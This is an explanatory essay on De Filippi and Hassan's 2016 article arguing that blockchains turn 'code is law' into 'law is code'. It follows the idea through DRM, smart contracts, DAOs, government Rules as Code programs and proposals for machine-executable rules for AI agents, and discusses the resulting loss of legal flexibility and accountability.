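# "From Code Is Law to Law Is Code": De Filippi and Hassan's 2016 Article on Blockchain as a Regulatory Technology

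## What did "code is law" mean, and where does the article start from?

Software on the internet has long enforced rules that lawyers wrote first. In December 2016 the legal scholar Primavera De Filippi and the computer scientist Samer Hassan argued, in *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*, that blockchains (shared records that many computers keep with nobody in charge) are starting to change that order, because people now write some rules as software from the outset. They expected this to make rules cheaper to enforce, but worried about how it would affect the law's flexibility and the public's influence over it.

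The article appeared in *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet, in volume 21, number 12, dated 5 December 2016. Francesca Musiani and Cécile Méadel edited the special issue, which covered distributed network architectures. These networks spread work across many machines instead of running everything through a central server. The papers came out of the closing symposium of ADAM, a research project that studied the social, political, economic and legal sides of such networks from 2010 to 2014, according to Musiani's announcement of the issue. The article reflects this background, with about half of it concerning the internet before blockchains, mainly copy protection and file sharing.

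De Filippi and Hassan tell the history of law and computing as a series of steps. Publishers first put statutes and cases into databases. Programmers then built systems to help officials and businesses apply tax or financial rules. As the internet spread, software began to enforce rules on users directly, a stage that the American law professor Lawrence Lessig made famous in 1999 with the slogan "code is law". The article's subtitle, *From Code Is Law to Law Is Code*, reverses his slogan to name the step they thought was just beginning.

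### Lessig's slogan

In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), Lessig described four constraints on what people do. The first is law. He may not drive faster than 55 miles an hour, and the state will punish him if he does. The second is social norms. Other people frown on trying to buy a friend, though no statute forbids it. The third is the market, which constrains him through prices that limit how many potatoes he can get for an hour of teaching. He called the fourth architecture, meaning the physical world as people find it, whether or not somebody made it so. He cannot see through walls, for example, so he cannot easily snoop. All four constraints act on a person at once, and they can reinforce or undercut one another.

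Online, software and hardware constrain people as walls do in a physical space. Programmers decide whether a site requires a password and whether activity on a service can be traced back to the user, and users experience those choices as facts about the place. "Code is law" is therefore a narrower claim than it seems. James Grimmelmann, in *Regulation by Software* (2005), called it a misleading way of saying that code is architecture. In the second edition of his book, *Code* (2006), Lessig accepted the lawyers' objection that a legal restriction reflects a society's deliberate choice, while a restriction in software need not. He only asked readers to ignore such differences for a while and see what they learned.

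Lessig meant "code is law" as a warning, so quoting it as a boast about software reverses his meaning. Many early internet users believed that governments could never control the network and that freedom was part of its nature. Lessig replied that the network had no nature. People had designed it one way and could redesign it, and companies were already doing so for their own reasons. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, an essay of January 2000, he gave the example of RealJukebox, a music program that secretly examined users' hard disks and reported back to its maker, though no legislature had voted for this. If citizens kept government out and did nothing else, he wrote, "we will allow the coders to select our values for us".

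In an April 1999 column, *The Code Is the Law*, Lessig also predicted that copyright holders would be the first to turn to code, increasingly going to programmers instead of Congress because code was faster, cheaper and more reliable than legislation. He advised people to ask about software, as they already do about statutes, whose interests it serves and what is lost in exchange.

The idea was not Lessig's alone. In *Lex Informatica*, Joel Reidenberg, another American law professor, had argued that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on everyone who uses a network. He called those rules *lex informatica* and, more hopeful in tone than Lessig, urged policymakers to understand and even encourage them. Lessig credited him, and Grimmelmann calls the article the most important forerunner of the slogan. Reidenberg also did not think technology would displace law. Kaminski (2023)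 reads him as holding that law online was inevitable because it grows out of human practices and needs. De Filippi and Hassan credit him too but misdate the article, giving 1992 in their text and 1997 in their reference list. It appeared in the 1997–98 volume of the *Texas Law Review*, and legal scholars generally cite it as 1998.

### Before the act or after it

De Filippi and Hassan build most of their argument on the difference between ex post and ex ante enforcement. Ex post enforcement happens after someone breaks a rule, when police, courts or an injured party respond. Ex ante enforcement makes breaking the rule impossible or difficult in the first place. Lessig had drawn nearly the same distinction using the example of a brick wall, which physically prevents people from walking through, so no later punishment is needed.

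The timing determines whether a person can choose to break the rule. A driver with a sick child in the back seat might decide to speed and risk a fine, but could not do so in a car that will not exceed the limit. Grimmelmann adds that many legal rules have no effect until one party takes the trouble to invoke them, whereas a software rule operates every time the program runs.

The article draws the contrast between law and code a little too sharply. De Filippi and Hassan write that traditional law can only be enforced after the fact, but a court can issue an injunction before any harm occurs, and a licensing office can refuse a permit. They are more careful about software, conceding that skilled users find ways around the code and limiting their claim to everyone else.

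They also thought Lessig's "architecture" covered too much. A river and a park bench that nobody can sleep on both limit what people do, but somebody designed the bench. Code is also designed, and it is far easier to produce. Anyone with a computer can write it, copies cost almost nothing, others can alter it, and it crosses borders in seconds. They argue that an individual has little influence over law, norms or markets, but can write a program that ends up constraining many strangers. Grimmelmann had gone further and treated software as a fifth kind of constraint. Like a wall, it works automatically and immediately, but programmers can build into it almost any rule they can describe precisely.

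### Copyright as the worked example

The article's main example is digital rights management (DRM), software that limits how people can open, copy or change a digital work. Copyright gives authors control over copying, but the internet made that control very hard to exercise because anyone could make a perfect copy of a song and send it anywhere. Suing people one by one was slow, so publishers built restrictions into their products. For example, a music file could be copied only a limited number of times, a DVD could not be copied, and a PDF could not be changed.

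The best-known exception to copyright in the United States is fair use, which lets people use parts of a work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching or parody. Whether a use is fair depends on who is copying, how much, and why. A DRM program can count copies, but it can't determine from the file whether the user runs a pirate site or a school library. De Filippi and Hassan observe that designers of these systems generally leave such exceptions out, so the software blocks lawful as well as unlawful copying, and users can't exercise the rights the law gives them.

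The loss is larger than it would have been in print. As Lessig explained in *Code*, reading a printed book makes no copy, so copyright law does not apply. Opening a digital book makes a copy in the computer's memory, which brings every use within reach of copyright law. Readers had also had a good deal of freedom because checking what each of them did with a book would have cost publishers too much. Once checking became cheap, Lessig argued, society had to decide for the first time whether to protect that freedom deliberately.

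Users responded by writing software to get around the restrictions. The best-remembered program, DeCSS, removed the encryption on DVDs, and attempts to stop its distribution failed. The legal scholar Julie Cohen argued that users should have a right to break such systems wherever they block fair use. Legislators mostly chose to protect the systems instead. A 1996 treaty of the World Intellectual Property Organization committed its members to act against circumvention, and many countries then made it illegal to bypass copy protection without the rights holder's authorization. The law now protected the software that enforced copyright, even where that software restricted more than copyright did.

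Code can also help people escape the law, and De Filippi and Hassan use Napster as an example. Napster launched in 1999 as a service for sharing music files. Its users held the songs, but a company ran the central index that listed where to find each one. Record companies could therefore sue that company, and the service soon closed. In later file-sharing systems such as BitTorrent, users exchanged pieces of files directly with one another. De Filippi and Hassan present this design as a deliberate response to Napster's closure, because it left no central point for a court to shut down. They report that every legal attempt to shut down BitTorrent had failed.

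That is true of the protocol but less true of the people around it. In 2009 a Swedish court convicted the men behind The Pirate Bay, a site that helped users find BitTorrent files. The technology survived, but authorities could still identify and prosecute the individuals involved.

Some file-sharing programs required users to upload before they could download more, which made cooperation a condition of taking part. No legislation required this, and no court enforced it.

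### How states kept a hold on code

In De Filippi and Hassan's account, governments can still regulate the internet. Software companies, device makers and online services have offices, staff and bank accounts in some country and are subject to its laws. Even if a state cannot watch millions of users, it can give orders to the few firms they depend on.

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American service that hosts other people's material can avoid liability for copyright infringement in it, provided it takes items down when a rights holder complains. De Filippi and Hassan point out that this leaves the service little choice but to comply, even when it suspects the complaint is mistaken. Two American bills of 2011–12, SOPA and PIPA, would have extended liability to firms that merely linked to an infringing site, advertised on it or handled its payments. The bills failed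 after a public outcry, but they show how many firms stand between a user and a file, any of which could be put under pressure.

Lessig had already described how governments can regulate behavior indirectly. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, but it can also tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements against them, or order manufacturers to reduce the nicotine. Only the ban addresses smokers directly. For the internet, he imagined a law requiring browsers to offer a "kids mode" that would tell websites the user was a minor. Two companies made about 90 percent of browsers at the time, and he thought they were too prominent to evade such a law. He objected, however, that when a government acts through someone else's product, citizens may not realize it has acted and then cannot hold it responsible.

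All of these methods need a firm in the middle, and the designers of blockchains set out to do without one.

### Blockchains and smart contracts

The first blockchain was the transaction record of Bitcoin, a digital currency that somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed in 2008 and launched in January 2009. Files are easy to copy, so a dishonest user of digital money could spend the same coin twice. Banks prevent this by keeping the accounts themselves. Bitcoin has no bank, so thousands of computers each keep the full list of transactions.

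To make a payment, the payer signs a message with a secret digital key and sends it to the network. Other computers check that the signature is valid and that the payer has not already spent the money. Some of them, called miners, gather recent payments into a block and race to solve a mathematical puzzle that takes a lot of computing. The winner adds the block to the record and receives new coins. SCL's *Blockchains not Bitcoin*, written for technology lawyers, explains that strangers use their processor time to confirm other people's trades because they can earn this reward.

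Each block also contains a short digital fingerprint of the block before it. Changing an old payment would change its block's fingerprint, which would no longer match the copy in the next block. Correcting that copy would change the next block's fingerprint, and so on to the end of the chain. A forger would have to redo the puzzles for all of those blocks while overtaking the rest of the network. De Filippi and Hassan write that nobody can alter the data afterwards and that new entries need the approval of more than half the computers. Both statements are slightly inaccurate. Approval in Bitcoin depends on computing power rather than the number of computers, and a large enough share of a network, acting together, can rewrite recent entries or switch to a different version of the record. Entries are therefore very hard to remove, but not permanent.

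Bitcoin's record mostly tracks payments. Ethereum, which the programmer Vitalik Buterin described in 2014, also stores and runs programs called smart contracts. The term is older than blockchains. The computer scientist Nick Szabo set out the idea in a 1997 article that also appeared in *First Monday*. The usual example is a vending machine, which takes the coin and releases the can without either side having to trust the other or go to court.

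Suppose an insurer agrees to pay a farmer if less than 20 millimetres of rain falls in June. They write that rule into a program stored on the blockchain, and the insurer sends the money to the program. In July the farmer sends a message that starts the program. Every computer that maintains the blockchain runs the same code on the same data and gets the same result. If rainfall was below the limit, the money moves to the farmer. The insurer cannot back out halfway, and the programmer cannot step in unless the code includes a way to stop or amend it.

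The program can use only data that is already on the blockchain, so somebody has to put the rainfall figure there. De Filippi and Hassan use the standard term for a source of such outside data, an oracle. It may be a sensor, a data feed or a person. Both parties have to trust it, because if the figure is wrong, the program still automatically pays the wrong party.

Despite its name, a smart contract is a program, and De Filippi and Hassan note that most have no legal contract attached. Whether a smart contract creates obligations that a court would recognize depends on how the parties entered into it.

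Programmers can also link many smart contracts into a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which holds funds, charges for services and pays people for work under fixed rules. According to De Filippi and Hassan, a DAO no longer needs its creator, and nobody can shut it down unless its code provides a way to do so. Napster, by contrast, had a company behind it that the record industry could sue.

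## How does law turn into code, according to the article?

De Filippi and Hassan divide the history of law and computing into four phases. Suppose a law bans shops from selling alcohol after ten at night. In the first phase, a publisher puts the text of the law online. In the second, an inspector enters the time of a sale into a program, which works out whether the sale was legal. In the third, the till blocks alcohol sales after ten. In the fourth, the rule exists only in the till's program, with no law passed first, and whoever writes the program chooses the hour.

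De Filippi and Hassan describe the step into the fourth phase as a move from implementing a provision "into code" to drafting it "as code". The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If the till stops selling at nine, a shopkeeper in the third phase can point to the law and complain of a bug. In the fourth phase, nine o'clock is the rule because there is no earlier text to check the code against.

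This is also what they mean by a regulatory technology. People can use it both to define rules in code and to enforce them, whether or not any legal rule lies behind them. (Elsewhere the term usually means software that helps firms comply with rules a regulator has already written.)

The third and fourth phases are harder to separate than this suggests. File-sharing programs that made users upload already enforced a rule with no law behind it, yet De Filippi and Hassan put them in the third phase. They also list DRM, vending machines, phones locked to one network and cars with built-in speed limits as early smart contracts. They concede that the difference from DRM is "conceptual (rather than technical)". A blockchain removes the need for a trusted intermediary, but otherwise adds little to software's power to enforce a rule. In their view, the change is that people intend smart contracts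 to replace legal contracts, which earlier software only supported. If so, nobody can tell from the code alone which phase a program belongs to, because the same program could be in the third phase if the parties had also signed a contract and in the fourth if they hadn't.

### A token for every copy

The article's main example is a hypothetical copy-protection system that runs on a blockchain. Under the first sale doctrine, which American and European law both recognize, someone who lawfully buys a book or a record can resell it without asking the copyright owner. Resale is difficult with a digital song because its copies are identical. Ordinary DRM can't tell them apart, so the seller could hand over one copy and keep another.

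De Filippi and Hassan suggest linking each copy of a song to its own token on a blockchain. A blockchain already stops people from spending the same coin twice, so it can also stop them from selling the same token twice. An owner who wants to resell a copy transfers its token, and the attached rights pass to the buyer.

Smart contracts then handle the terms. A listener who wants to remix the song sends a small payment to the program, which grants a license and unlocks that use. The money goes straight to the rights holders. Collecting societies, which gather fees when works are played in public, could pay authors in real time the same way. De Filippi and Hassan also imagine a state requiring device makers to use a smart contract for the private copying levy, a charge that some countries add to the price of blank discs and hard drives to compensate rights holders.

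The levy puts an existing rule into code, since a legislature has already imposed the charge. The payment that unlocks a use can go further. De Filippi and Hassan note that the program could charge whether or not copyright covers the use. It could bill a critic for quoting two lines of a lyric, for instance, or a reader for opening a novel whose copyright expired a century ago. Copyright law entitles nobody to those payments, so the programmer has made a new rule.

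Resale would also depend on the programmer. Under the first sale doctrine, buyers can resell their copy even if the publisher objects, but they could resell a token only if its code allowed it. The code could block transfers or charge a fee for each one.

The token also does not by itself stop people from copying the song. The blockchain holds the token, but the file is stored on somebody's computer. For the token to control who can play the song, the publisher has to encrypt the file and supply a player that checks the blockchain before opening it. That player is conventional DRM, and users can break it as they broke DVD encryption. A seller could remove the encryption, transfer the token and keep listening.

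De Filippi and Hassan supply most of this objection themselves. They know that people get around DRM, and they admit that a blockchain can't show whether someone who sells the token for a car has also handed over the car. The same is true of a song. Yet they write that tokens might bring back resale "without the need to rely on any contractual or legal means". That is too strong, because the system would need the laws against breaking copy protection as much as existing DRM does. The token would provide a public record of who holds a license and a quick way to pay for one, which is useful mainly to people willing to pay.

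### Two claims in one slogan

"Law is code" combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people are using smart contracts in place of legal contracts. The second is that lawyers and legislators are starting to write ordinary law more like software, because software will have to carry it out.

De Filippi and Hassan support their claim about contracts mostly by describing what smart contracts are meant to do, citing Szabo's original idea, the hopes of people in the blockchain community and their own copyright example. They write that the risk "has become a reality" in contracts, but they don't name a trade in which smart contracts have displaced written ones. They also observe that most smart contracts have no legal contract attached. This could support the claim if code has replaced the legal contract, but it could equally mean that most of these programs do jobs for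 which nobody would have written a contract.

They offer even less evidence for the claim about legislation. At one point they predict that lawyers and legislators "could increasingly be tempted" to draft rules in the style of technical ones. Later they say this is already happening, and that statutes and contract clauses have become more specific and more precisely worded in recent years. They cite no study and give no example from any country. The mechanism is plausible, though. A program can't easily apply the phrase "within a reasonable time", so an official who wants to automate a decision has a reason to write "within 14 days" instead.

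Better evidence has appeared since 2016, and it comes from governments that were not using blockchains.

### Rules as Code

In 2018 a New Zealand government team of legislative drafters, policy specialists and programmers spent three weeks trying to turn two statutes, the Rates Rebate Act and the Holidays Act, into software. They agreed on what each concept meant and drew the decisions as a tree, then wrote both readable rules and code from that plan. One product was a calculator that shows low-income ratepayers how much rebate they can claim. The team called the approach Rules as Code.

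In *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper, Mohun and Roberts (2020) developed the idea into a general proposal. Governments publish rules in words, and every agency, bank and software firm that needs them as code translates them separately, making its own mistakes. Mohun and Roberts proposed that the government publish an official coded version alongside the text, ideally drafting the two together, so that everyone else could use it directly. They thought this would suit prescriptive rules that people apply repeatedly, and they did not want to replace legislators or judges.

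Mohun and Roberts left open the legal status of the coded version, including whether the government is liable if a company follows official code that turns out to be wrong. They were more definite about the effect on drafting, writing that Rules as Code "forces and demands" that more rules be clear and precise. They present this effect as a benefit, though De Filippi and Hassan had worried about it.

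Drafting text and code together doesn't fit neatly on either side of the article's distinction, because neither version comes first and a programmer's question may change the wording of the statute. Not everyone uses the term this way, and Jersey LDO, the island's legislative drafting office, warns that people apply it to approaches that are sometimes incompatible. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, arranges these approaches by how far they change the law. Some only label the parts of a statute so that computers can search it. Catala, a programming language designed for French tax law, puts law into code quite literally, placing code beside each passage of the legal text it translates while a lawyer checks the programmer's work as it is written. At the far end, drafters would write the code first and generate the readable text from it, which would be law drafted as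 code. Diver treats this as an extreme that most people in the field are not aiming for.

Governments have mostly adopted systems nearer the Catala end. *Rules as Code in practice* (Lindqvist, 2026) reports that the Netherlands has used Rules as Code since 2008, the year before Bitcoin's launch, and that its tax administration now processes more than 50 million decisions a year with rule-based systems. The Dutch rules are written in a restricted form of Dutch that states a result and then the conditions for it. Mohun and Roberts knew of no large-scale use in 2020, probably because they had in mind official code that a government produces along with the law. The Dutch tax office writes code for its own use in carrying out tax law.

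GovCMS, Australia's shared platform for government websites, made Rules as Code available to its agencies on 27 August 2026, according to The Drop Times' *GovCMS Makes Rules as Code Available in Production*. The first use was an eligibility checker. There too, agencies translate existing legislation and policy into code.

Germany is planning something closer to the OECD proposal. Hesse (2026) reports in *Gesetze als Programmcode* that in November 2026 the country's federal and state digital ministers approved a three-year trial called "Law as Code", to begin in early 2027. Legislators would model suitable rules digitally while making them, and the executable code would accompany the legal text. People would still decide cases that involve discretion. The trial will draw on a project in the state of Thuringia, where officials have been testing software on building permits since October 2025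 and had checked several dozen applications by the announcement.

None of these programs replaces the text of the law with code. *Law as Code*, an initiative of Germany's federal innovation agency SPRIND, calls for "official legal code" to appear beside the text, but the word "official" alone doesn't settle which version should take precedence if they conflict.

Diver argues that coded versions of laws should never have legal force. If a court found a gap in a rule that existed only as code, the judge would explain in words how to fill it, and a programmer, probably one working for the government, would have to interpret the judgment to rewrite the program. The court would then no longer have the final say on what the law means.

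Code can govern people even when it has no legal force. Diver cites a report by the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, which found that the software behind the Universal Credit benefit departed from the legislation it was supposed to apply. A claimant who doesn't know this has little reason to question the result.

Denmark provides the best support for the claim that legislators are writing more like programmers. Its officials test whether each new law can be implemented digitally. Danish policy is to use simple rules and unambiguous terms wherever possible, so that less depends on an official's judgment and software can process more cases. Germany has been moving the same way. German officials have worked on a "digital check" for draft rules since 2023, and Behörden Spiegel (2026) describes a new federal center that helps civil servants write rules suited to digital use.

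De Filippi and Hassan were therefore right about the direction, at least for these countries, though blockchains had little to do with it. It is harder to say how far the change has gone, because a requirement to test bills for digital use shows only what governments want from their drafters. Showing that statutes as a whole have become more precise would take a comparison of old and new laws.

### Rules for AI agents

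Some proposals from 2026 return to the idea of writing rules as code from the start, because the rules are intended for machines to follow. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests writing laws that AI systems can execute directly, instead of relying on them to interpret English correctly.

In this scheme, each rule pairs a condition with a consequence. One rule might classify anyone who has signed the contract as an employee, and another might allow employees to enter the office. Given that Alice has signed, the program applies the first rule, then the second, and concludes that she may enter. It can also show each step. Wiles extends such a contract into the operating code of an AI guard dog named Fluffy, so that a person can trace the dog's actions to specific rules.

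The hard part of turning law into code is writing the rules. Wiles takes a rule that anyone who is blond or not wearing a tie should leave the room, and shows that the full formal version takes several lines of logical symbols, which Wiles admits no lawyer will ever write. Wiles therefore tried having GPT-4 translate four legal statements from English into code. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but contained the wrong rule, and two of those put obligations on the wrong people. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. But a program that runs smoothly while applying the wrong rule is a problem whether a person or a model wrote it, and the mistake is much easier to catch when there is an English text to compare the program with.

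In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) focus more on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. They propose registering agents and tying each one to an identified legal person. "Smart legal instruments", legal terms that a computer can evaluate, would govern what the agent may do and take account of the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of each act. The authority granted by the responsible person could also be revoked, whereas the DAOs that De Filippi and Hassan described were potentially unstoppable.

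Neither proposal needs a blockchain. Wiles uses Wolfram Language, an ordinary programming language, and an ordinary database could hold the register that Blycha and colleagues want.

A rule written as code can also leave breaches possible and respond to them afterwards, much as a court would. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, describe eFLINT, a language for executable rules that separates what someone is able to do from what they are permitted to do. A program can let a forbidden act happen, record it as a violation and trigger a penalty or compensation. Van Binsbergen and colleagues think any general system will need this, because people interpret the same rule differently and some duties require actions that software can't force anyone to take.

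## What do flexibility and accountability lose when rules become code?

De Filippi and Hassan expected rules written as code to fit unusual cases less well than rules written as legal text. They also expected the people bound by coded rules to find it harder to challenge a rule or hold its author responsible.

### Why translation narrows a rule

Legislators can't foresee every case, so they keep laws flexible by choosing words broad enough to cover cases they haven't thought of. A bylaw that bans vehicles from a park, for example, covers electric scooters even if none existed when the council passed it. Broad words also cover cases that nobody meant to include, such as an ambulance coming for a collapsed jogger. A judge can deal with both kinds of case by considering the facts and what the council was trying to achieve.

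A programmer building a gate to enforce a ban on vehicles in a park has to decide beforehand what counts as a vehicle and which vehicles are exempt. The exemptions will probably cover ambulances but not a neighbour driving an injured jogger to hospital in her own car. For this reason, De Filippi and Hassan hold that translating a legal rule into a formal language almost always narrows it.

Programmers still have to interpret a rule when they turn it into code, but they do so before any case has come up. The article cites research by Lucas Introna and Niall Hayes on software that detects plagiarism. Programs had trouble recognizing borrowed ideas, so most looked for matching strings of words. They didn't account for legitimate quotation, so a student who quoted properly could appear to have plagiarized.

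When a rule is written as code, each added exception covers only an emergency that somebody has already imagined. "From Code Is Law to Law Is Code" warns of a door lock that opens only for someone with a valid cryptographic token, so in a fire it would stay shut to anyone without one. The programmer could connect the lock to a smoke alarm, but that wouldn't help if somebody had a heart attack behind the door.

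The lock's rule is too narrow, though, and nobody can break it. A "no entry" sign has no exception for fires either, but a rescuer can walk past it and explain later. A program that records violations instead of blocking them, as eFLINT allows, would leave the rescuer equally free. So the danger comes from combining a rigid rule with ex ante enforcement, and a designer can drop that kind of enforcement and still use code. Lawmakers can also step in earlier. Building regulations commonly require electric locks on escape routes to release when the fire alarm sounds.

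### Freezing the future

Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, explains more fully why code is rigid. Someone must define exactly what a term covers before a program can apply it. With ordinary legislation, a parliament enacts the rule, officials apply it, and a court ultimately decides what it means. Writing the rule as code combines those steps. Hildebrandt says that code "freezes the future" because the program keeps applying the interpretation chosen when it was written, whatever happens afterwards.

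Programmers can add branches to cover more situations, but Hildebrandt expects the resulting decision trees to grow endlessly and still cover less than a single open term such as "unreasonableness". She also doubts that machine learning would solve the problem. A car might learn to detect a tired driver, but a smart contract that raises the driver's insurance premium still needs somebody to set a threshold for tiredness in advance.

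That reply rests on the premise that software needs all its categories fixed in advance, which is weaker now than it was in 2016 or 2020. A current language model can apply the word "reasonable" to a description of the facts without a numerical threshold, and a smart contract could use the model's answer.

Hildebrandt's other point still holds. De Filippi and Hassan value vague words mainly because they can be applied to new cases, and Hildebrandt adds that people can argue about what they mean. If a law requires "reasonable notice", a tenant can tell a court that three days was not reasonable, and the landlord has to explain why it was. If a program accepts three days, the tenant can dispute only the program itself. Hildebrandt thus supports the article's premises about general rules and the role of judges, and adds a reason why losing flexibility also means losing accountability.

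As long as people can still appeal, she expects them to take more cases to court, complaining that a system has misclassified them or ignored their rights. She worries that legislators and companies would then restrict appeals to keep automation cheap. This is a prediction, and she gives no example of a legislature that has done so.

### Ambiguity in code

De Filippi and Hassan too readily accepted one supposed benefit of code, that technical rules leave little or no room for ambiguity and so remove the need for a judge to interpret them. Grimmelmann argues in *All smart contracts are ambiguous* (2019) that no program can be free of ambiguity, because its text doesn't determine what it does until programmers and users agree on how computers should run the language.

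His simplest example is the expression 3/2 in the programming language Python. It gives 1 in version 2.7, which drops the remainder when dividing whole numbers, and 1.5 in version 3.7. The meaning of the expression therefore depends on which version its author had in mind.

People who run a blockchain make the same kind of agreement, and they can change it. In 2017, Bitcoin's users disagreed about how many transactions each block should hold, and the blockchain split into Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash. A 32-megabyte block later became valid on Bitcoin Cash but remained invalid on Bitcoin. Grimmelmann concludes that the meaning of anything on a blockchain could change if its users upgrade the underlying system.

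Grimmelmann's argument does less damage to the flexibility argument than his title suggests. A judge can use a vague word in a statute to make a sensible exception for one person, but a disagreement over which version of Ethereum counts doesn't help somebody stuck behind a locked door. Grimmelmann also accepts that, on any given system, a program's meaning is far more definite than an ordinary contract's. He even supports the case for vagueness by citing the scholar Karen Levy's point that businesses may leave terms loose on purpose so that they can adapt when circumstances change.

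His argument weakens the case for accepting rigid code in return for certainty. He writes that ordinary language shifts gradually, whereas smart contract languages have "occasional earthquakes".

### Rules without a vote

De Filippi and Hassan's broadest complaint about accountability is that private programmers make rules without democratic debate. Legislatures have procedures for debating a society's rules, and they publish the result. A software company can impose a rule on its own and keep the source code secret, so users may not even know the rule exists.

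This describes DRM better than it describes public blockchains. *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2024) notes that anyone can read a public blockchain's rules, though not everyone can understand them, and that the rules also bind the people who wrote them. Many DAOs also let members vote on changes. But votes usually come with tokens, and a few large holders often have a huge share of them, so the voting is closer to a shareholders' meeting than to an election. In other DAOs, a handful of people hold the keys needed to upgrade the code.

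A defender of smart contracts could also reply that nobody votes on private agreements anyway. Landlords write leases and shops write returns policies without consulting the public. People accept this partly because they can go elsewhere, and partly because public law limits what these terms can do. The democratic argument against private smart contracts therefore depends heavily on whether those legal limits still work. It is stronger in its own right when software carries out a statute, or when people can't realistically avoid the system.

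### Contracts without safeguards

A court can refuse to enforce an agreement if one side was a child, made it under threat, or never really consented, or if the terms are unconscionable, meaning extremely unfair. The law supplies these protections, so contracts rarely mention them. De Filippi and Hassan warn that a smart contract bypasses them, because the network will run any technically sound program even if the agreement behind it is invalid.

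Suppose a man threatens his aunt until she promises him her savings. If the promise is on paper, she can refuse to pay. He would have to sue her, and he should lose. If she has already put the money into a smart contract, the program pays him on the agreed date, and she has to sue to get it back.

She can still do so, because automatic payment doesn't stop a court from ordering the nephew to return the money. Klass, a law professor at Georgetown, notes that scholars disagree about whether using a smart contract always produces a legal contract. That disagreement may not matter to the aunt, because courts can order people to return money they obtained by threats even without a valid contract. The safeguards therefore still apply, but after the payment instead of before it.

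That is good enough when the other party is a nephew or an insurer with an office, but much less useful against a stranger. De Filippi and colleagues write that people usually trade on public blockchains under pseudonyms, which makes it "virtually impossible" for a claimant to recover a loss. This is a little too pessimistic, since they also cite a 2022 case in which the High Court of Singapore could not readily identify the people suspected of stealing digital assets but issued orders to cryptocurrency exchanges to prevent disposal of the assets.

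A Manhattan jury took only about two hours to convict a Maryland cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering over the theft of more than $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. The prosecution said he had exploited bugs in the exchange's software. Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reported earlier in the trial that the defence argued the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard". The verdict shows that taking money by means the code allowed can still lead to a criminal conviction, at least when investigators find a suspect.

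Most people who lose a few hundred dollars can't expect that kind of investigation. *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (Arnone and Giacalone, 2026) describes users who can't reconstruct what happened to their money, find out who is responsible, or work out which country's courts to approach. Some give up valid claims. Arnone and Giacalone would limit smart contracts to narrow tasks, such as holding disputed assets until the parties settle or somebody with authority decides. They also want people to be able to suspend, review or override a program before it takes an irreversible step. The design hasn't been tested on real users, but it would put the safeguard before the money moves, which is when the aunt needed it.

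### Where courts regain a hold

De Filippi and Hassan concede that smart contracts can't escape the legal system entirely. A program that depends on events outside the blockchain needs an oracle to report them, and the parties may need a court if something goes wrong. De Filippi and Hassan call these "choke points", where the law can still be applied. An oracle is often a person or company with an address, so a judge can question them or give them an order.

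An oracle can also restore some of the flexibility that code removes. Grimmelmann cites a well-known American case over a contract for frozen chicken. The buyer thought "chicken" meant young birds suitable for frying, while the seller thought any chicken would do. The court found evidence on both sides, and the buyer lost for failing to prove the narrower meaning. In a smart contract for the same sale, the oracle's report on whether the seller had delivered would determine whether the birds counted as chicken.

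The oracle makes the kind of judgment a judge would make, but it doesn't have to hear both sides or give reasons unless the parties arrange for that. If they name a professional arbitrator as their oracle, they get something close to ordinary arbitration with automatic payment. They also have to trust the arbitrator, although they used a blockchain to avoid trusting anyone.

Not every smart contract has such a choke point. Some oracles combine reports from many users and reward those who agree, so a court has no obvious party to address. A smart contract that only moves digital money between accounts may not need an oracle.

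### The DAO

De Filippi and Hassan compare a DAO without a kill switch to a biological virus, which a government can't stop from spreading by passing a law. They don't discuss a real case that, months before their article appeared, had tested how hard it is to stop a DAO.

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum whose members would vote on which projects to finance. In 2016 it raised over $150 million in less than a month. The code for leaving the fund sent departing members their money before it reduced their recorded balance, so an attacker could claim the same balance repeatedly. In June an attacker used this flaw to move about a third of the fund into a separate contract.

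The fund's rules kept that money locked for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. In July most of them installed new software that changed the record and returned the money to the investors. Others refused, because they thought the point of a blockchain was that nobody could do this. They kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

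Under the fund's written terms, its code on "the Ethereum blockchain" took priority over any explanation in words. As Grimmelmann points out, "the Ethereum blockchain" no longer referred to a single blockchain after the split. The attacker kept the money on one blockchain, and the investors got it back on the other.

The rescue showed that people can override a smart contract. A program on a blockchain runs as written only while enough people keep running the underlying system unchanged. But the rescue was a poor substitute for a legal remedy. No court heard the investors or the attacker, nobody had a duty to help, and those with power over the code were not answerable for how they used it. The investors recovered their money because the loss was large enough to worry people across the whole network. Somebody who had lost $500 to the same bug could hardly have asked everyone to change their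 software. De Filippi and colleagues call the change a political decision and treat it as exceptional, so it offers little reassurance about accountability.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash has been harder to stop. It is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pools money from many users. A user pays in from one address and later withdraws to another, so an observer can't easily connect the two. People use it both for ordinary privacy and to hide stolen money.

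On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that it had helped a North Korean hacking group launder stolen funds. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to deal with the listed contracts. The website went down, a public copy of the source code disappeared, and police arrested one of the developers, but the contracts kept running. De Filippi and colleagues cite a report that users deposited more than $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024.

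A group of users challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The statute let the Treasury block foreign property, but the court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The lack of control over the program that had worried De Filippi and Hassan had become a legal reason the government could not sanction it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

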